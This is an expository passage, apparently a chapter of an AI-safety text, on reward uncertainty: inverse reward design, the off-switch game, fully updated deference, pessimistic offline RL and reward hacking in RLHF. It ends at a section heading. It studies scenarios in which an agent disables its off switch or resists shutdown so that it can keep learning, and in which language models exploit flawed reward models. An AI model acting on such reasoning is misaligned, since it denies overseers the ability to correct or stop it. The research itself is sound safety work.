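Suppose a rover's designer assigns −1 to each cell of dirt, −3 to each cell of grass and 0 to lava, which no training path crosses. The true lava weight therefore doesn't affect the likelihood, and its posterior is the same as its prior, which we take to give equal probability to +5, 0 and −8. Assume that the training evidence has established the true weights of dirt and grass as −1 and −3.

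The rover now has to reach a target. The straight route crosses four cells of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses ten cells of dirt.

| Route | Lava is +5 | Lava is 0 | Lava is −8 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6 | −4 | −20 | −6 | −20 |
| Detour | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A rover that takes the proxy literally expects −4 from the straight route and drives through the lava. A rover that maximises expected reward under the posterior does the same, because −6 is better than −10. It knows that it is uncertain about lava, but this makes no difference to its choice. Averaging a path's reward over the possible weights gives the same number as using the average weights:

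E[w·φ] = E[w]·φ.

The average lava weight is −1, so the rover behaves exactly as if it knew that lava was as harmless as dirt. The argument holds for any posterior, as long as the agent can't learn more about the reward while it acts.

To get caution from the posterior, the agent needs a different rule for choosing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw a set of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and apply the worst-case rule to them. One version takes the worst case once for the whole path ξ:

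maximise over ξ: min over i of wᵢ·φ(ξ).

The other takes it separately at each step, where s is the state the agent is in:

maximise over ξ: Σ over the steps of ξ of [ min over i of wᵢ·φ(s) ].

Both versions choose the detour in the lava example, but they can disagree when there are two unfamiliar terrains. Suppose the rover also meets ice, and its sample contains two sets of weights: lava +5 with ice −8, and lava −8 with ice +5. A third route crosses four cells of dirt, one of lava and one of ice. Its reward is −7 under either set of weights, so the per-path planner chooses it over the detour. The per-step planner assumes −8 for each of the unfamiliar terrains, scores the route at −20 and takes the detour.

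The per-step planner guards against a reward function that is not in its sample, just as the robust planner guarded against ground with the worst features of both sand and clay. Yet it was substantially more reliable in preliminary tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this is because a sample covers the posterior imperfectly. If there are three unfamiliar terrains and each independently has a 1/5 posterior probability of being bad, a single draw is bad on all three with probability 1/125. A sample of 50 draws contains such a draw only about a third of the time. The per-step planner needs only a bad draw for each terrain separately, which the sample almost certainly contains.

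### The reference-point problem

In the lava example, dirt had the same weight under every hypothesis, so the rover had a fixed standard of comparison. In general there is no such standard, so the worst case depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. For example, a rover might have to choose between a north route and a south route under two candidate reward functions.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Average | Worst case |
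|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| South | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 1 |
| North, after the shift | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| South, after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows describe the same routes with the south route's features subtracted from both. North is still better by 2 under candidate A and worse by 1 under candidate B. A planner that averages over the candidates chooses north either way, but a worst-case planner chooses north before the shift and south after it. Once south is the zero point, the worst-case planner chooses north only if north scores higher under every candidate. Shifting the training features in this way does not affect the posterior, because the change cancels between the numerator and Z, so the problem arises only in planning.

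Rewards are relative, so the planner has to compare each path with something. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three baselines:

- They gave the initial state a reward of 0 under every candidate. A robot with this baseline tends to stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly.
- They set the average feature counts from training to zero, so that the robot falls back on behaving as it did in training.
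- For each candidate wᵢ, they subtracted log ∫ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)) dξ, a measure of how much reward the environment offers under that candidate. A path then scores well if it compares well with the alternatives under every candidate.

The training baseline worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps and usually had a path like the ones the robot knew. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right baseline to depend on the situation. For example, a surgical robot should not use a baseline that makes it stop moving halfway through an operation.

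### The Lavaland experiments

"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in Lavaland, a grid world in which a robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. The experiment measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell under each of four conditions.

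In the first experiment, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. The second experiment tested for reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward function. For example, a boat in a racing game might circle to collect points instead of finishing the race. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, one sensor registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target.

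The other two conditions replaced the indicators with 50 random numbers whose mean and variance depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. In the "raw observations" condition, the designer fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the "classifier features" condition, the designer trained a classifier to recognise the three terrains and assigned the rewards to its output.

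The robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning entered lava less often than a robot that maximised the proxy, and they reliably avoided it in the first two conditions. With two sensors, a reward function based on the first was as plausible as one based on the second, so the robot went to a target that both sensors detected. The results with raw observations were similar, even though the robot had no indicator for lava. Many reward functions fitted the training terrains equally well, and some penalised the unfamiliar pattern.

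Classifier features were much harder for every method. The classifier had to label each lava cell as dirt, grass or target, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as the target and attract the robot that followed the stated reward literally. Inverse reward design also did worse, because the behaviour it inferred from came from planning over classified terrain. It had to match that behaviour with a linear reward on the raw numbers, and also identify which of those numbers should be treated as uncertain.

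The method has several limits. The robot avoids whatever is unfamiliar, so it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The inference requires the robot to solve planning problems repeatedly, which is slow in complex environments. It also assumes that the true reward is close to some weighted sum of the features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no such sum would be right. Finally, the model treats the designer's errors as random and independent, but real designers may make the same kind of mistake every time, and none took part in the experiments.

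### Asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected progress to come mainly from asking the designer follow-up questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) replaces the single proxy with a series of small choices. The paper gives an example of how a single proxy can fail. Alice, who is training an assistant to buy flights, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best training flight, a nonstop daytime flight for $7. She does not notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys a cheap one.

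Plain inverse reward design can't fix this, because Alice's proxy only reveals which flight was best. In the active version, she chooses between two reward functions that ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but choosing the second shows that she minds flying overnight. Picking the best of five reward functions has five possible results, while comparing them in pairs can reveal a full ranking, of which there are 120 possibilities. Small questions also make the normalising constant easy to compute, because it covers only the options offered.

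The agent picks the question with the highest expected information gain:

H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)].

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers the agent can't predict. The second subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the agent knew the true reward, so the agent doesn't ask about options that Alice herself would struggle to choose between.

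Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flights described by 20 features and on a grid of hot and cold objects. They used up to a million candidate reward functions and simulated the answers. Even small questions chosen at random did better than plain inverse reward design after about five answers, and carefully chosen ones did better still. But the agent plans with the posterior mean, so it is no more cautious than the rover that drove through the lava. It also can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training.

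*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) addresses both problems. The agent groups the environments it encounters during use into batches and asks about each environment, so its questions can cover new features. Meanwhile, it plans cautiously, either by assuming the worst-case reward at each step or by subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average reward. In simulations, the agent identified the true reward function after 10 to 30 answers, depending on the size and number of batches, and after about 40 when every batch introduced new features. The single-environment version came close after about 50 answers but never identified it completely.

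While it was still unsure, the cautious agent often stayed near its starting point and gave up much of the available reward, which Liampas calls blindness to success. A strong variance penalty can cause a worse failure, in which the agent chooses something harmful because it is sure of the harm. The lava weights of +5, 0 and −8 have a variance of about 29, so a planner that subtracts the variance scores a lava cell at about −30. It would rather cross a cell that every candidate scores at −25. The worst-case planner avoids this mistake because it scores lava at −8, the lowest of the three weights.

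Later work also treats the stated reward as a flawed starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has people compare the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy, then corrects the proxy only where it wrongly gave high reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) again considers the worst case, training a policy against a set of plausible proxies that are all sufficiently correlated with the true reward.

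### The off-switch game

An agent that can consult a mentor before acting can be cautious without a worst-case rule. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with three options. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for a mentor, who either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot wants to maximise the mentor's utility but doesn't know what the plan is worth to the mentor.

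Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4.8 = 1.2. If the mentor knows the plan's worth and chooses rationally, waiting for the mentor's decision gives +10 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, for an expected value of 6. The robot gains 4.8 by leaving the switch alone, even though it maximizes only expected value.

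This is consistent with the mean-reward argument, which applies when an agent can't learn more about the reward. Here, the mentor's decision provides new information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational mentor is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. They compare this result to the theorem that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

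The result changes if the mentor makes mistakes. Let the mentor choose wrongly with probability ε, whatever the plan is worth. Waiting then has an expected value of

6(1 − ε) − 4.8ε = 6 − 10.8ε.

With an error rate of 10 per cent, waiting is worth 4.92, still far better than acting at once. The robot stops deferring when the error rate ε exceeds 4.8/10.8, or about 44 per cent. The mentor may also make fewer errors when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a mentor who lets the plan proceed with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the plan's worth and β now measures how error-prone the mentor is. With β = 5, the mentor wrongly stops the good plan 12 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 8 per cent of the time, so waiting is worth about 4.89.

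A confident robot tolerates much less error from its mentor. If the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.95 and −12 with probability 0.05, acting at once is worth 8.9, and the robot stops deferring when the mentor errs more than about 6 per cent of the time. A robot that is certain of the plan's worth gains nothing by deferring, and does worse if the mentor might choose wrongly. Sometimes a robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

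Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which plan to propose. In simulations, exaggerating the robot's uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more plans to choose from. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with an imperfectly rational mentor will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the mentor's preferences.

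### Deferring and learning

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small rate of error in a user's answers can remove an assistant's reason to defer. An assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to its user is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking a user who always answers correctly has an expected value of 40.5. If more than about 1.2 per cent of the answers are misleading, booking without asking is better. Answers can mislead because of a noisy line, or because people lie about their preferences, even to themselves.

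The theorem about free information still holds in this case, but deferring differs from learning because an assistant that defers has to do what the user says, instead of listening and then choosing for itself. If 2 per cent of answers are misleading, deferring is worth slightly less than 40. Listening is worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever the user said. Neth does not find this very reassuring.

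Neth also notes that agents designed to be averse to risk or ambiguity may avoid information altogether, like the maximin player who would pay not to hear about the ball. This creates a conflict between the two designs in this section. Suppose the robot in the game with payoffs of +10 and −12 uses the worst-case rule, and the mentor errs 10 per cent of the time. If the plan is bad, waiting for the mentor has an expected value of −1.2, because the mentor might let the plan through. Switching itself off guarantees 0, so the robot does that and never asks. With the same mentor, the expected-value robot asks, and its expected payoff is 4.92. A designer who wants an agent to be cautious alone and also willing to consult a mentor can't apply the worst-case rule to both decisions.

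### When deference ends

A robot also defers less as it learns. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order from a mentor at each step and uses the orders to infer what the mentor wants. The paper proves that if the mentor is imperfect, a robot that acts on its best estimate of what the mentor wants does better on average than one that always obeys. As the estimate improves, the robot eventually follows only the orders that are actually best. This is good for the mentor as long as the estimate is converging on the truth.

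Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an advanced agent would resist being switched off even before it had learned which utility function is the true one. Suppose the agent thinks two functions are equally likely. Optimising the right one achieves 100, optimising the wrong one achieves 0, and a compromise achieves 50. If people switch the agent off and pursue their own aims, they achieve 60 by the true standard. The agent would rather be switched off than guess or compromise, since each of those has an expected value of 50. But it could achieve 100 by avoiding shutdown, studying people until it knows which function is right, and then optimising that one. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

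Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. In their game, the mentor's decision is the only source of information about the plan. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. One possible fix is to make the agent believe that it can't learn the true utility function by observing people. Arbital argues that this also removes the agent's reason to defer, because it defers only if it thinks that people's behaviour reflects the true function.

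Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI debated the objection in 2022. Russell first replied that "keep observing" is itself a plan that people might object to, for instance if the robot is blocking a railway line. Unless the robot is certain that observing is harmless, it should announce the plan and wait, as in the original game. He also replied that the agent in such examples can become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave every other goal a probability of zero. If the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1 per cent off, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of the utility they could have had.

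Yudkowsky answers that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which may be long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the possibilities that remain. He thinks this average will be far from human values for any learning rule anyone can currently write down. Russell compares specifying such a rule to writing an algorithm for square roots, which is much easier than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, but says nobody knows the rule. He adds that even an agent with a perfect rule would not let people switch it off.

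*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* argues that the main question is whether the agent can end up with a wrong model of human utility that nothing can correct. If the true utility function is among its hypotheses and the evidence can single it out, an agent that stops deferring does little harm, because by then it is pursuing what people want. Otherwise, uncertainty only delays the point at which the agent stops deferring while pursuing the wrong goal. The off-switch theorem therefore protects people mainly while the agent is learning. Neth adds that specifying the right prior is presumably as hard as specifying the right reward, which the game was supposed to make unnecessary.

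### When the reward class is wrong

Milli and colleagues show how a wrong set of hypotheses can make a robot disobey from the first order. Suppose three actions have features [−1, −1], [0, 0] and [1, 1]. No weights make the middle action better than both others. If the mentor orders the middle action for a reason that neither feature captures, the robot will conclude that the mentor has made a mistake.

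In their simulations, the true reward depended on ten features. A robot whose model lacked some of them obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than necessary but still learned the right weights in the end. They conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features. Mindermann and colleagues found a similar failure when the agent wrongly assumed that the true reward had no interactions between features. The agent became confident in an incorrect estimate of the reward, with a narrow posterior but high regret.

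Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. A robot that uses the most likely weights, ignoring any prior, should agree with almost any single order when that order is its only evidence. The robot therefore obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one alone, whether some plausible weights would make that order the best choice. If too many orders fail, its model probably lacks a feature, so the robot keeps obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing and equally well when none were. But every feature varied at every step, so a missing one soon affected the orders. The test would not detect a missing feature that stayed constant throughout the first ten orders, as lava was absent from all of Alice's maps.

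## Pessimism when learning from a fixed set of data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must choose a policy using only a fixed set of records, each containing a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Unlike an agent that questions its designer or watches a mentor, it can't gather more evidence while it works. Researchers study this setting for fields such as medicine and driving, where records are abundant but experiments are costly and risky.

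The agent can still be cautious about what the data leave uncertain. Pessimism means valuing an action by a low estimate that is plausible given the evidence, while optimism uses a high one. In this section, regret is how much less expected reward the chosen policy earns than the best policy, unless another comparison policy is named.

### Two routes with unequal records

Suppose a rover's logs cover two routes, and every trip earns a reward between 0 and 1. A thousand trips through a valley averaged 0.7, and two trips over a ridge averaged 1.0. The rover must pick one route to use from now on.

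Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. With A options, n records of an option and a failure probability δ, the margin of error is

b = √( ln(2A/δ) / (2n) ).

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses this margin as the penalty in its simplest pessimistic rule. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.047 for the valley and 1.047 for the ridge.

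| Route | Trips | Average | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley | 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.653 | 0.747 |
| Ridge | 2 | 1.0 | −0.047 | 2.047 |

The ridge's interval covers every possible mean, so we have learned almost nothing from two trips. A greedy rule compares the averages and picks the ridge. An optimistic rule compares the upper limits and also picks the ridge. A pessimistic rule compares the lower limits and picks the valley. If every further ridge trip also earned 1.0, the pessimistic rule would switch to the ridge only after 19 ridge trips in total.

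The greedy rule fails because the option with the highest average probably got lucky, even though each average is as likely to be too high as too low. Rashidinejad and colleagues give an example in which the best option always pays 0.5 and the others pay 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If there are twenty others with one record each, the chance that at least one of them paid out is 99.7 per cent. The greedy rule then picks one that did, and earns an average of 0.25 less per trip than the best option would, however many records there are of the best option.

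### Planning with a penalty

In a task with several steps, one overestimate can distort the value of everything that leads to it. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, address this with pessimistic value iteration, for tasks that last H steps:

1. Start at the last step and work backwards.
2. For each state and action, use the records to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the next state.
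3. Subtract a penalty Γ, which is larger where the records say less.
4. Keep the result between 0 and the most that the agent could still earn.
5. Choose the action with the highest result, and use that result as the state's value when planning the step before.

The penalty Γ must be large enough that, with high probability, no estimate in step 2 is wrong by more than Γ. In problems with few states, a suitably scaled Hoeffding margin is enough.

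Suppose the rover first drives to a crater or a plain and then surveys it. Both drives earn 0.5 and have many records, so each has a penalty of 0.05. Surveying the crater earns 0.9 on average, but it has so few records that the penalty is 0.6, which leaves 0.3. Surveying the plain earns 0.6 on average with a penalty of 0.05, which leaves 0.55. Driving to the crater therefore scores 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.75, and driving to the plain scores 0.5 + 0.55 − 0.05 = 1.0. Without penalties, the scores would be 1.4 for the crater and 1.1 for the plain. The rover drives to the plain because it has too few records of surveying the crater.

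Jin and colleagues prove that, as long as the penalty is valid,

regret ≤ 2 × the sum of Γ over the H steps, averaged over the path of the best policy.

If the best policy sends the rover to the plain, the rover loses at most 2 × (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2, even if the records of the crater are useless.

The choice between the valley and the ridge shows why only the records of the best policy matter. The chosen route's true mean is at least its lower limit. That limit is at least as high as the best route's lower limit, because the rule picks the route with the highest one. The best route's lower limit is at most two margins below its true mean. The regret is therefore at most twice the best route's margin, whatever the chosen route's margin is. If the valley is best, the rover loses at most 0.094. If the ridge is best, this bound is too loose to be useful, but the rover still can't lose more than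 1 − 0.653 = 0.347.

The same argument, applied to an optimistic rule, gives twice the margin of the chosen option. That works well for an agent that keeps learning, because the margin shrinks each time the agent picks that option, but the margin doesn't shrink when the set of records is fixed.

Rashidinejad and colleagues express coverage as a single number C, the largest ratio between how often the comparison policy takes an action in some state and how often the records show it. For a single choice, C is 1 divided by the comparison option's share of the records, and the regret of the pessimistic rule is of order √(C/N) for N records, ignoring logarithmic factors. If that option accounts for a tenth of 10,000 records, C is 10 and √(C/N) is about 0.03. The records need to cover only the comparison policy, whereas earlier theory usually required them to cover every state and action. The comparison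 policy doesn't have to be the best one, so the pessimistic rule does nearly as well as any policy that the records cover, such as that of the careful drivers who produced them.

A better guarantee is sometimes available. If the best option appears in more than half the records, an agent can copy the most common choice. When the share is 80 per cent and there are 100 records, copying has an expected regret of at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while √(C/N) is 0.11. Enlarging the penalty turns the pessimistic rule into copying, and shrinking it gives the greedy rule, but Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that no single setting is best both when the best option is in the majority and when it is not. However, when the agent faces two or more situations and its decisions do not affect which comes next, one setting is nearly optimal in both cases.

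Hoeffding's margin also does not depend on how much the outcomes vary. A thousand trips that each earned exactly 0.7 get the same penalty as a thousand that each earned either 0 or 1. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes such penalties as overly pessimistic and reviews penalties based on the variance instead.

Practical algorithms came before most of this theory. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2020, lowers the estimated value of actions that don't appear in the data. Other algorithms add penalties to a learned model of the environment or keep the policy close to the one that produced the data. Robust planning needs a set of candidate models, which in this setting comes from the data.

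### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dispute that pessimism is uniquely right. They study rules that choose the option with the highest

average + α/√n.

The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, greedy when it is zero and optimistic when it is positive. For any moderate α, the worst-case regret is provably within a logarithmic factor of the lowest that any algorithm can achieve. That lowest regret depends mainly on the option with the fewest records, which for the rover is the ridge, with two. Greedy and optimistic rovers do badly if the ridge is poor, while a pessimistic rover does badly if the ridge is excellent.

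No rule is best in every environment. Xiao and colleagues prove that any algorithm that is close to the best possible in one environment has arbitrarily larger regret than some other reasonable algorithm in another. In ordinary bandit problems, by contrast, an agent that keeps learning can be near-optimal in every environment. Jin and colleagues called pessimism minimax optimal, but according to Xiao and colleagues, that result holds when each problem is weighted by the variance that the best policy induces.

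The case for pessimism depends on which environments are likely. Suppose there are ten options, five with plentiful records and five with one record each, and every set of five is equally likely to be the well-recorded one. The regret bound for pessimism is lower than the one for optimism in at least 251 of the 252 possible cases. Optimism has the advantage when the well-recorded options are the five worst. In simulations with two options, each rule won half the time. As the number of options grew, pessimism beat both alternatives on nearly all problems.

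Xiao and colleagues also give a criterion that does favour pessimism. It divides the regret by the difficulty of predicting the best option's value from the records. On this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a slowly growing factor, while greedy and optimistic rules can be arbitrarily worse. But the criterion gives less weight to regret when the best option is poorly recorded, which is exactly when pessimism fails. They present the criterion as a description of when pessimism helps.

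The analysis assumes that every option's mean reward lies between 0 and 1, so missing an excellent ridge can lose as much reward as driving over a terrible one. If a terrible ridge might destroy the rover, driving over it is a much worse mistake than missing an excellent one. Much of the safety case for pessimism depends on this difference, which the analysis leaves out.

### Learning to Be Cautious

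A penalty based on counting records doesn't work for an agent that sees photographs, because it never sees exactly the same one twice. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty by training 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same familiar examples, with different random starting settings and the examples in different orders. The networks' predictions agree on familiar inputs but may differ on new ones, so the ensemble has the same role as the posterior over designers' rewards in inverse reward design.

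The agent then plans with a method called k-of-N. It repeatedly draws N reward functions from the ensemble, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and adjusts the policy to do better on those. This roughly maximises the policy's average performance over the worst k/N share of the ensemble. The method maximises the average over the whole ensemble if k equals N, and comes close to the worst-case rule if k is 1 and N is large.

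Suppose 90 per cent of the networks predict that an action earns 1, the rest predict that it earns −4, and all of them predict that a fallback earns 0.25. The action's average is 0.5, so a 10-of-10 agent takes it. Ten draws include one bad network on average, so the worst seven average about 0.29 and the worst six about 0.17. An agent with N = 10 therefore takes the fallback if k is 6 or less. Raising N with k fixed also makes the agent more cautious. For k = 1, the chance that the worst draw is a bad network rises from 65 per cent with ten draws to 88 per cent with twenty.

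Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested this on tasks where the cautious action is progressively harder to identify. In the simplest task, the agent sees one of 60,000 handwritten digits and receives a reward of 1 for naming it correctly and 0 otherwise. An eleventh action, "ask for help", always gives a reward of 0.25. Nobody tells the agent that this action is safe, but because the reward never changes, all the networks learn to predict 0.25 for any image. When the image is unfamiliar, though, their predictions for the other ten actions differ.

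The agent then saw clothes and letters, without any feedback. When it made a separate policy for each image, the 1-of-20 agent asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothes and 68 per cent of the letters. That was 46 and 69 times as often, respectively, as an agent that relied on a single network. The letters it tried to name were mostly ones that look like digits, such as O and S. When one policy had to cover all the images, it asked for help on only 29 per cent of the clothes and 6 per cent of the letters. With a single policy, the method ranks reward functions by their average over thousands of images, and a function that is bad for one image may be fine for the rest.

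The next task had no help action. An agent that named the digit *a* earned *a* + 1 if it was right and lost (*a* + 2)/9 if it was wrong. Naming 9 therefore earned 10 or lost 1.22, while naming 0 earned 1 or lost 0.22. A random guess loses 0.1 on average whichever digit the agent names, so naming a low digit is cautious only in that less is at stake. When shown clothes, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 agents chose lower digits than the others.

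In a third task, help was only sometimes available, and an input showed whether asking would earn 0.05 or lose 1.22. The cautious agents asked much more often when help was available, and otherwise chose low digits. This caution led to fewer correct answers on familiar images. When the agent made a separate policy for each image and help was available, the 1-of-20 agent named 84 per cent of ordinary test digits correctly, compared with 99 per cent for the 10-of-10 agent.

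The last task was a driving game. The car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward, lost 2 for each space it drove in a ditch, and lost twice its speed when it hit an obstacle. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches in the familiar version, but also on the road in the new one. Agents that averaged over the ensemble almost always drove at full speed, because driving fast on the road clearly earned more points in the data. Some of the networks, however, had generalised from collisions in the ditch to collisions on the road, and the more cautious agents chose plans that did well under those networks' predictions. These agents drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles.

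The agent can choose its safe option only after learning enough about it. With noisy rewards and only 1 per cent of the digits to learn from, lowering k no longer made the agent ask for help, because the networks had not learned that asking always gives about the same reward. With 10 per cent of the digits, lowering k again made the agent ask for help, and the effect was stronger than with all the digits.

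The method also needs a lot of computing time, about 50 GPU hours for each image experiment. It assumes that the agent knows exactly how its actions change the state, and it must evaluate the agent's policy exactly on every round. Mohammedalamen and colleagues say that both restrictions would have to be removed for most practical uses.

### Learned reward models in language-model training

Developers of language models face the same problem when they train on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which they prefer. Training then adjusts the language model to score well, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The comparisons are a fixed set of data, and the language model can produce responses unlike any that people judged. In a form of reward hacking, training favours responses that the reward model scores too highly, just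 as the greedy rover picked the ridge.

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023) extends pessimistic value iteration to rewards inferred from human choices. It proves that regret falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of records, the same rate as when the agent observes rewards directly. For language models, researchers usually train several reward models and combine their scores using the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

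Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. Imagine an opponent who can shift probability towards low rewards but pays a price for moving away from what the reward models jointly predict. With β as the price per unit of change, the reward that the language model should maximise is

−β ln E[exp(−r/β)].

This approaches the average reward as β grows and the minimum reward as β approaches 0. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, it is below the average by the variance divided by 2β.

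Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is −1.

| β | Exact formula | Average minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.96 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives the response a score far below that of any of the models. The same fault made a variance-penalising planner choose certain harm over uncertain lava. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because finer details of the distribution are even harder to estimate than the variance. With five models, the typical error in the variance is already 71 per cent.

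If the designer instead treats the uncertainty in a standard Bayesian way, with no opponent, the minus signs in the derivation become plus signs and uncertainty raises the reward. With β = 1, the response in the example scores 0.81 instead of 0.18. As in the bandit results of Xiao and colleagues, uncertainty alone does not determine whether to be optimistic or pessimistic. The designer chooses pessimism out of concern about reward hacking.

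### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

An ensemble reveals only errors on which its members disagree. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that the damage from a flawed reward model can grow exponentially with the size of its errors and as developers weaken the penalty for drifting. Training on the average of enough reward models comes as close as desired to training on the true reward if their errors are unbiased, but the damage from a shared error persists. For example, averaging 100 models reduces independent errors of size 1 to about 0.1 but leaves a shared error of 0.5 unchanged. Taking the lowest of the models' scores doesn't help either when every model overrates the same response.

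*Helping or Herding?* (2023) documents several reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent. It also points out that worst-case methods based on the limited number of comparisons do not account for uncertainty from the representations that models learn in pretraining. Reward models built from the same pretrained network share those representations, so they may make the same mistakes.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on the judgements of several evaluators instead of one. The reward rose more smoothly, but training still collapsed, as it had with a single evaluator. After an initial improvement, the ensemble's reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell. The model had apparently found strategies that earned high rewards from all the evaluators.

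A penalty can instead be based on how unfamiliar a response is. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply such a penalty to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks the one it scores highest. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unusual responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of the error from each response's score. Exploration methods in ordinary reinforcement learning use the same kind of error as a bonus for novelty.

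They ran their tests on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with up to N = 512 responses per problem. They trained the penalty only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
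| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution in the wrong format first among 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. A more flexible network reproduced the features better but was worse at selecting responses, because it also learned to reproduce unfamiliar features.

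On MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BigBench-Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning, the best method did not use the reward model at all. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's scores were misleading on problems much harder than those it was trained on. The penalty avoided this problem by favouring responses that looked typical, but it cannot identify unusual responses that are correct.

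## A pessimistic Bayesian agent with a mentor

An agent that learns only from fixed records can't test the options it rejects. Cohen and Hutter designed a pessimistic agent that keeps learning while it acts and can hand any decision to a mentor. As in the theorem on curiosity, the environment never resets, and what happens next may depend on the whole history. They wanted an agent that would probably never cause a new kind of disaster, even one that nobody could specify in advance.

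### The worst case over the most probable models

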